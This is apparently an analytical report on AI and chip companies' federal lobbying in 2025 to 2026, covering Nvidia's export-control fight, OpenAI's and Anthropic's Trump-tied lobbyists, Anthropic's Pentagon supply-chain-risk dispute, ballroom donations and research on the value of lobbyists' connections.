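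Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (9 September 2025) reports supporters' argument that the provision would relieve shortages in the United States. Sellers such as Nvidia would have had to check that they had no backlog of American orders before supplying Chinese buyers. The proposal did not ban sales to China outright, but it could have had much the same effect while American demand exceeded supply.

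Lawmakers left the provision out of the defence bill in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on 3 December, two days before the text was due for release.

Nvidia's fourth-quarter report, which the investor site Quiver Quantitative reproduces, lists the defence bill and Senate amendment 3505 to it, but not the GAIN AI Act by name. It also lists the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chips from being smuggled to countries that can't buy them legally. A third bill, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, would have banned exports of advanced AI chips to China unless Congress approved them.

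### Jensen Huang's meetings

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much of the most important lobbying himself. He met Trump several times in 2025. The Wire China describes him as bypassing the bureaucracy to make deals with the president, when the National Security Council had lost many of its technology specialists and the Commerce Department's export office was short of staff. At the press conference on 11 August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Two analysts told the magazine that this sounded a lot like Nvidia's private talking points. Asked whether Nvidia might sell China a cut-down version of a much better chip, Trump said he thought Huang was coming to see him again about it.

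On 3 December Huang met Trump to discuss export controls and then went to Capitol Hill to see Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees those controls. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that Huang told journalists he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". This is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act, though Nvidia did not want it as a legal requirement. He also said Nvidia could no longer sell China degraded chips, because Chinese buyers wouldn't accept them. The H20 was a degraded chip, so by December Huang wanted more than the July reversal had given him.

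*Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025) reports that Huang and the senators discussed the H20 and Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, called the discussion healthy. John Kennedy, a Republican member of the committee, skipped the meeting because he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on sales to China. Democrats were not invited, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang should testify in public instead.

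Huang's meeting with the president probably came too late to affect the defence bill. Bloomberg Law had reported the provision's exclusion more than two hours before Reilly reported on the meeting. Nvidia's disclosures do not show that the two met.

### No contract with the best-known Trump-tied firms

Nvidia donated to the White House ballroom, but Public Citizen's *Ballroom Lobby-Blitz Creates New Favor Seeking Opportunities for Lobbyists* found no 2025 contract between the company and Ballard Partners, Miller Strategies or Michael Best Strategies. Public Citizen did not check Continental Strategy, but that firm does not appear in Legis1's list of Nvidia's outside firms for the third quarter or in any known Nvidia filing. Nvidia is unlikely to have hired any of these firms earlier, because it did little federal lobbying before late 2022.

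Nvidia's connections to Trump were therefore Huang and individual lobbyists, chiefly Barber and Isakowitz on its own staff and Lai at BGR. All three lobbyists had worked in Trump's first administration and as congressional aides, but none is known as a Trump fundraiser. Nvidia's next important appointment had no Trump connection. In June 2026 it hired Bruce Andrews to run its government affairs, according to *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs, sources say* (Cherney, 2026). Andrews was a Commerce Department official under Obama and later ran government affairs for Intel.

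### How much Nvidia spent

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $640,000 in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. The Revolving Door Project puts the 2025 total at $4.97 million. Nvidia's quarterly reports add up to slightly less, $4.92 million, with $3.46 million for the first nine months (a figure the shareholder group ICCR also uses) and $1.46 million for the last three.

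The near-eightfold rise probably exaggerates how much more Nvidia lobbied. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months To Lobby* notes that in early 2024 the company was paying two outside firms $80,000 each per quarter. That comes to exactly $640,000 over a year, which leaves nothing for Nvidia's own staff, whom the company had not yet registered as lobbyists. Some of the 2025 increase must therefore be the cost of work that Finkle and others were already doing but that Nvidia had not reported.

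Nvidia reported spending close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter. Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech’s Lobbying* (2025) gives $1.6 million for the first half of the year, which leaves about $600,000 for April to June, when the H20 ban was in force. Spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter, when the new outside firms started and the fight in Congress grew. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that it fell in the fourth quarter.

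BGR's fee was about 8% of Nvidia's total lobbying spending in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's average quarterly payment to Miller Strategies was about twice as large a share of OpenAI's lobbying spending. Nvidia's spending was still modest for a large technology company. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, and Google's parent company spent $16.62 million.

### Other chip companies

Micron, which makes memory chips, paid Miller Strategies $600,000, the same amount OpenAI paid the firm in 2025. Public Citizen's table lists Micron as a client that year. Among other chipmakers, AMD used Cornerstone, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC used Penn Avenue Partners, and GlobalFoundries used Ridge Path. None of these three lobbying firms is among the Trump-tied firms identified earlier. AMD nevertheless got the same 15% terms as Nvidia in August.

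Chip companies also want different things from the government, so Micron's contract may not concern export controls. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC, to make them, so it has little direct use for subsidies or tax credits for American factories. Its 2025 filings repeatedly mention export controls but not subsidies, tax credits or tariffs, although "semiconductor trade policy" could cover tariffs. In early 2024, one of its outside lobbying firms still listed the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

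Micron and GlobalFoundries have factories in the United States, so subsidies and tax credits matter more to them. TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan, has more reason to worry about tariffs. Some companies have several of these interests. Intel lobbied on both the CHIPS Act and export controls, according to Legis1, and the Biden administration's December 2024 limits on selling advanced memory to China also affected Micron's part of the industry.

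After the 2022 export controls, the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, a veteran technology lobbyist. A person familiar with their discussions told The Wire China that the companies had cooperated up to a point and so persuaded officials to keep the rules narrow. Nvidia, by contrast, had wanted "no line to be drawn", according to a former Commerce Department official. Mehlman still had access after Trump returned. On 10 December 2025 he joined technology executives at a White House meeting with Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the group pressed for more exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government.

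## What the hires achieved: evidence from December 2025 to late 2026

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* instructs the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It also tells the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous state laws. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money.

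OpenAI and Google, both clients of Trump-tied firms, had wanted something like this order. Bloomberg Government wrote that AI companies could cite it as evidence of their growing clout.

The order is much weaker than the moratorium would have been. A president can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to sue and persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it, which is harder when Congress has passed no general law on AI. Developers still have to obey the state law unless a court blocks it. A later president could also withdraw the order, so a lasting policy would need an act of Congress.

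The Washington Examiner reported that further attempts at preemption in Congress had also failed by early 2026. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in June Bruce Mehlman named AI as one of two subjects on which a divided Washington might legislate in 2027 and 2028. For now, preemption depends on the order and on whatever lawsuits the Justice Department can win.

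### Did the hires cause the policy changes?

The case that the hires worked rests mostly on timing. OpenAI retained Miller Strategies in November 2024. Within thirteen months, Trump had promoted OpenAI's Stargate project and signed an order against state AI laws the company opposed. Nvidia added three outside firms in mid-2025. By December, it had permission to sell better chips to China, and Congress had dropped the GAIN AI provision.

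But the moratorium failed while OpenAI was paying Miller, and Nvidia won back its H20 sales before at least two of its three new firms had started work. Nvidia, which had no known contract with the leading Trump-tied firms, is the closest thing to a comparison case, and it got at least as much from the administration as OpenAI did. Hiring one of those firms was evidently not necessary for success, though it may have helped the companies that did.

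One rival explanation is that officials already agreed with the companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the government and probably didn't need a lobbyist to persuade him that state regulation was a problem. A lobbyist could still have affected when the order came out or which laws it spared, but the disclosures would not show this.

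Jensen Huang's own access to Trump explains Nvidia's results better than any lobbying contract. *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang's Affair* (Anzalone, 2026), which draws on *Washington Post* reporting, says the chief executive used his friendship with Trump to secure the right to sell advanced chips to China. Later events suggest that the friendship was real but didn't protect him from others in the administration. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Huang resigned in November 2026, after a memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had leaked to the press. The memo alleged that Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Huang admitted the affair, but a source told the *Post* that Rubio had made the CIA's reporting sound more certain.

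Trump then privately tried to put Huang back in charge of Nvidia and left Rubio out of the effort, according to a CBS News report relayed by Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump’s secret maneuver* (2026). Few lobbyists could expect a president to do that for a client. Huang's departure could still help members of Congress who want tighter limits on chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026).

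Trade bargaining with China is another possible explanation for the chip decisions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the renewed H20 sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China dominates the supply of these magnets and had restricted their export. If Lutnick's account is right, the administration had its own reason to allow the sales, and Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered mainly by making the H20 seem a minor concession.

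Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). That is about forty times the $600,000 OpenAI paid Miller Strategies that year. The money was the Brockmans' own, but Brockman told *Wired* that he saw his political giving as serving OpenAI's mission. If the fees bought OpenAI some goodwill, it is hard to see why the much larger donation would not have bought more. Because the donation and the fees came in the same year, and the White House already favoured the policy, their effects can't be separated.

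Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Brian Ballard and the White House both play down their connection, but both have reasons to do so, and their statements are hard to check. A lobbyist wants to avoid a scandal about his access, even though he also wants clients to believe in it.

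### What research says connections are worth

Economists have better evidence on what lobbying clients pay for than on what they get in return. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. Comparing the earnings of connected and unconnected lobbyists would not have isolated the value of connections, because a former Senate aide may also be cleverer or know more about legislation.

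They therefore tracked the same lobbyists' revenue before and after their former boss left office. A senator's departure doesn't change a lobbyist's knowledge or ability, but it suddenly makes the connection worth much less. They calculated each lobbyist's revenue from the fees in disclosure reports and compared changes in it with changes for other lobbyists over the same period, to account for industry-wide changes. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue on average when the senator left. The drop was abrupt and lasting, and it did not continue an earlier decline.

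This is good evidence that clients pay for access. It doesn't show that access changes policy, because the study measured revenue. Clients could pay a premium for a lobbyist who gets them meetings that don't affect policy. They might also want early warning of a decision they can't change, or fear being the only company in their industry without a well-connected lobbyist.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi asked whether lobbyists sell connections or expertise. They used lobbyists' campaign contributions to identify which politicians they were connected to, then tracked which issues the lobbyists worked on when those politicians changed congressional committees. Many lobbyists switched to the new committee's issues, whereas a lobbyist selling expertise in health policy, for example, would be expected to keep working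 on health. The study also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did.

Ballard's own client accounts fit the first pattern. He is registered to lobby on AI in healthcare for Viz.ai and, since August 2026, on semiconductors for another client. It is unlikely that both clients chose him for his technical knowledge.

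But both studies are about Congress and use data from before Trump's presidency. His White House may reward personal connections more than a Senate office does, since one person can make the decision. The ties also differ, since Susie Wiles and Pam Bondi had worked for Ballard, while the lobbyists in the 2012 study had worked for the politician. So the 24% figure is a poor guide to how much of Ballard Partners' revenue depends on its connections.

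### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence that hiring a Trump-tied firm may not fix a client's problems with the administration. The company hired Continental in May 2025. In July, the Defense Department gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million, but by early 2026 the company and the department were fighting over which military uses of its models Anthropic would allow in classified settings.

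On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The same day, the defence secretary directed his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". This label keeps a supplier's products out of certain defence purchases. The government more typically applies it to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

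The department sent its formal notice on 4 March. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's petition to a federal appeals court against the decision, the department had concluded that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that milder measures would not be enough. The petition is dated 9 March. Anthropic's contract with Ballard Partners, which paid one of Trump's leading fundraisers to lobby the administration, took effect the same day.

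Anthropic added three outside firms in the first half of 2026, including Ballard Partners, and spent $490,000 on outside lobbying in the first quarter, according to Oprysko. Several firms shared that money, and Ballard worked on the account for at most the last three weeks of the quarter, so its fee was probably a modest part of the total.

Axios reports that Anthropic's own lobbyists listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among their subjects that quarter. They listed the same subjects from April to June. Yet Anthropic's second-quarter report lists only the House, the Senate, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments as the bodies they contacted, and not the Defense Department. This may be because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts communications with an agency about a court case, or because Anthropic had decided to try to change the department's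 position by lobbying those with authority over it.

For months after Ballard's hire, the government's treatment of Anthropic mostly got worse:

- On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case.
- By mid-May officials were sending mixed signals, as Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *One Government, Two Voices*, argued. A Pentagon leader saw an "opportunity" in Anthropic's Mythos model, according to GovCon Wire.
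- In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. The models went offline, and the company scrambled to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).
- On 29 June GovCon Wire reported that the government had let Anthropic restore one model, Mythos 5, for selected American organisations.
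- By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on the Mythos and Fable models.
- In early September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the supply chain designation still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.
- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it. One judge dissented, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

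Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The end of the export controls is the only result here that might count in Ballard's favour. The government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards to its models, according to a video published with Baeza Garcia's article. The safeguards are a simpler explanation for the decision than Ballard's lobbying. Ballard might still have helped Anthropic learn which safeguards would satisfy the Commerce Department, and the restrictions might have lasted longer without that help.

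This record also doesn't show that the firm was useless. Companies often hire expensive lobbyists because they are already in trouble, so bad results after a hire are partly due to that earlier trouble. The apparent successes are weak evidence for a similar reason. OpenAI wanted things that the White House was inclined to give, and it would probably have looked successful with a much less well-connected firm. Anthropic's experience does show that hiring Ballard doesn't reliably end a quarrel with this administration, at least when the client won't give up the position that started it.

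### The White House ballroom

Ballard, Jeff Miller and Reince Priebus attended a fundraising dinner for the new White House ballroom in October 2025. According to news reports, they helped raise the estimated $300 million for it. Public Citizen linked 17 of 26 donors to the three men's firms. Eleven used Ballard Partners, six used Miller Strategies and five used Michael Best Strategies, with some using two.

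The ethical objection is that a lobbyist who raises money for the president's favourite project may gain special leverage when he then lobbies for a client. The public also can't see this happening, because the law requires disclosure of campaign donations but not of donations to the ballroom. Journalists found five companies that Public Citizen counted but the White House's list left out. Two of them, both in healthcare, were Ballard clients.

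The answers have revealed little. The Trust for the National Mall, the charity that receives the money, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it "is not soliciting donations for the Ballroom" and had no part in designing or building it. It declined to say who was soliciting them. Another Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, called this "insultingly unsatisfactory".

The 17 donors are limited evidence that the lobbyists made a difference, because Public Citizen did not count the firms' clients that gave nothing. Ballard Partners alone had nearly 300 clients in 2025, and only eleven are known to have donated. Showing that the lobbyists mattered would require comparing how often their clients gave with how often similar companies that used other firms did.

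The evidence from technology donors is also inconclusive. Palantir, Micron, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each used at least one of the three firms. Nvidia, Google, Meta and HP donated without using any of them, so companies clearly had other ways of learning that a donation would be welcome. Nvidia received approval to sell more chips to China within a month of Public Citizen's report, but too much else was happening between Huang, Trump and China to show that the donation caused it.

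Public Citizen wants to ban federal lobbyists from raising money for a president's pet projects. Its milder proposal is to make lobbyists report any fundraising connection they arrange between a client and an official. That would be useful even if the ballroom donations were harmless, because it would disclose Ballard's most important tie to Trump, which the current forms leave out.

### Whether clients still pay

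AI companies kept increasing their lobbying budgets in 2026. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and nearly $2 million in the second, more in six months than in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $1 million and $1.2 million in the same quarters. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the industry's spending spiked again in the third quarter, as companies faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

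Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, but these totals don't show that Trump-tied firms were winning the business. The two top earners, according to Oprysko, were Mehlman Consulting, with more than $2.5 million, and Invariant. Both have long worked on technology policy and neither is known for ties to Trump, so expertise seems to sell about as well as access to the president, at least on AI. OpenAI spent $330,000 on outside lobbying that quarter, less than Anthropic, although OpenAI had far better relations with the White House. How much help a company needs may explain more of its spending than the results its lobbyists get.

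Some new clients did choose Trump-tied firms. SK Americas, the American arm of the South Korean conglomerate SK Group, hired Ballard Partners in August 2026 to lobby on "semiconductor-related policies and developments". The registration lists Ballard and his partner Justin Sayfie, whose only declared government post was on the commission that selects White House Fellows, according to Legis1. SK Americas already had several other firms, including Chartwell Strategy Group, which it paid $60,000 a quarter, so it apparently thought Ballard Partners could offer something they could not.

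A smaller company, US AI, signed with Continental Strategy the same month, Legis1 reports. It had paid another firm, Stinson, $80,000 in the first quarter, and had used Michael Best Strategies in 2018 and 2019, during Trump's first term.

SK Americas hired Ballard four months after Bondi left the Justice Department, so Ballard could still win a client after losing one of its two best-known former employees in government. Wiles stayed at the White House until November, and the first quarterly reports to cover a full quarter without her as chief of staff are due on 20 April 2027. If clients were paying mainly for access to her, Ballard's revenue should fall in those reports, much as the former Senate aides' did, but it may hardly change if they were paying for Ballard's own relationship with Trump.
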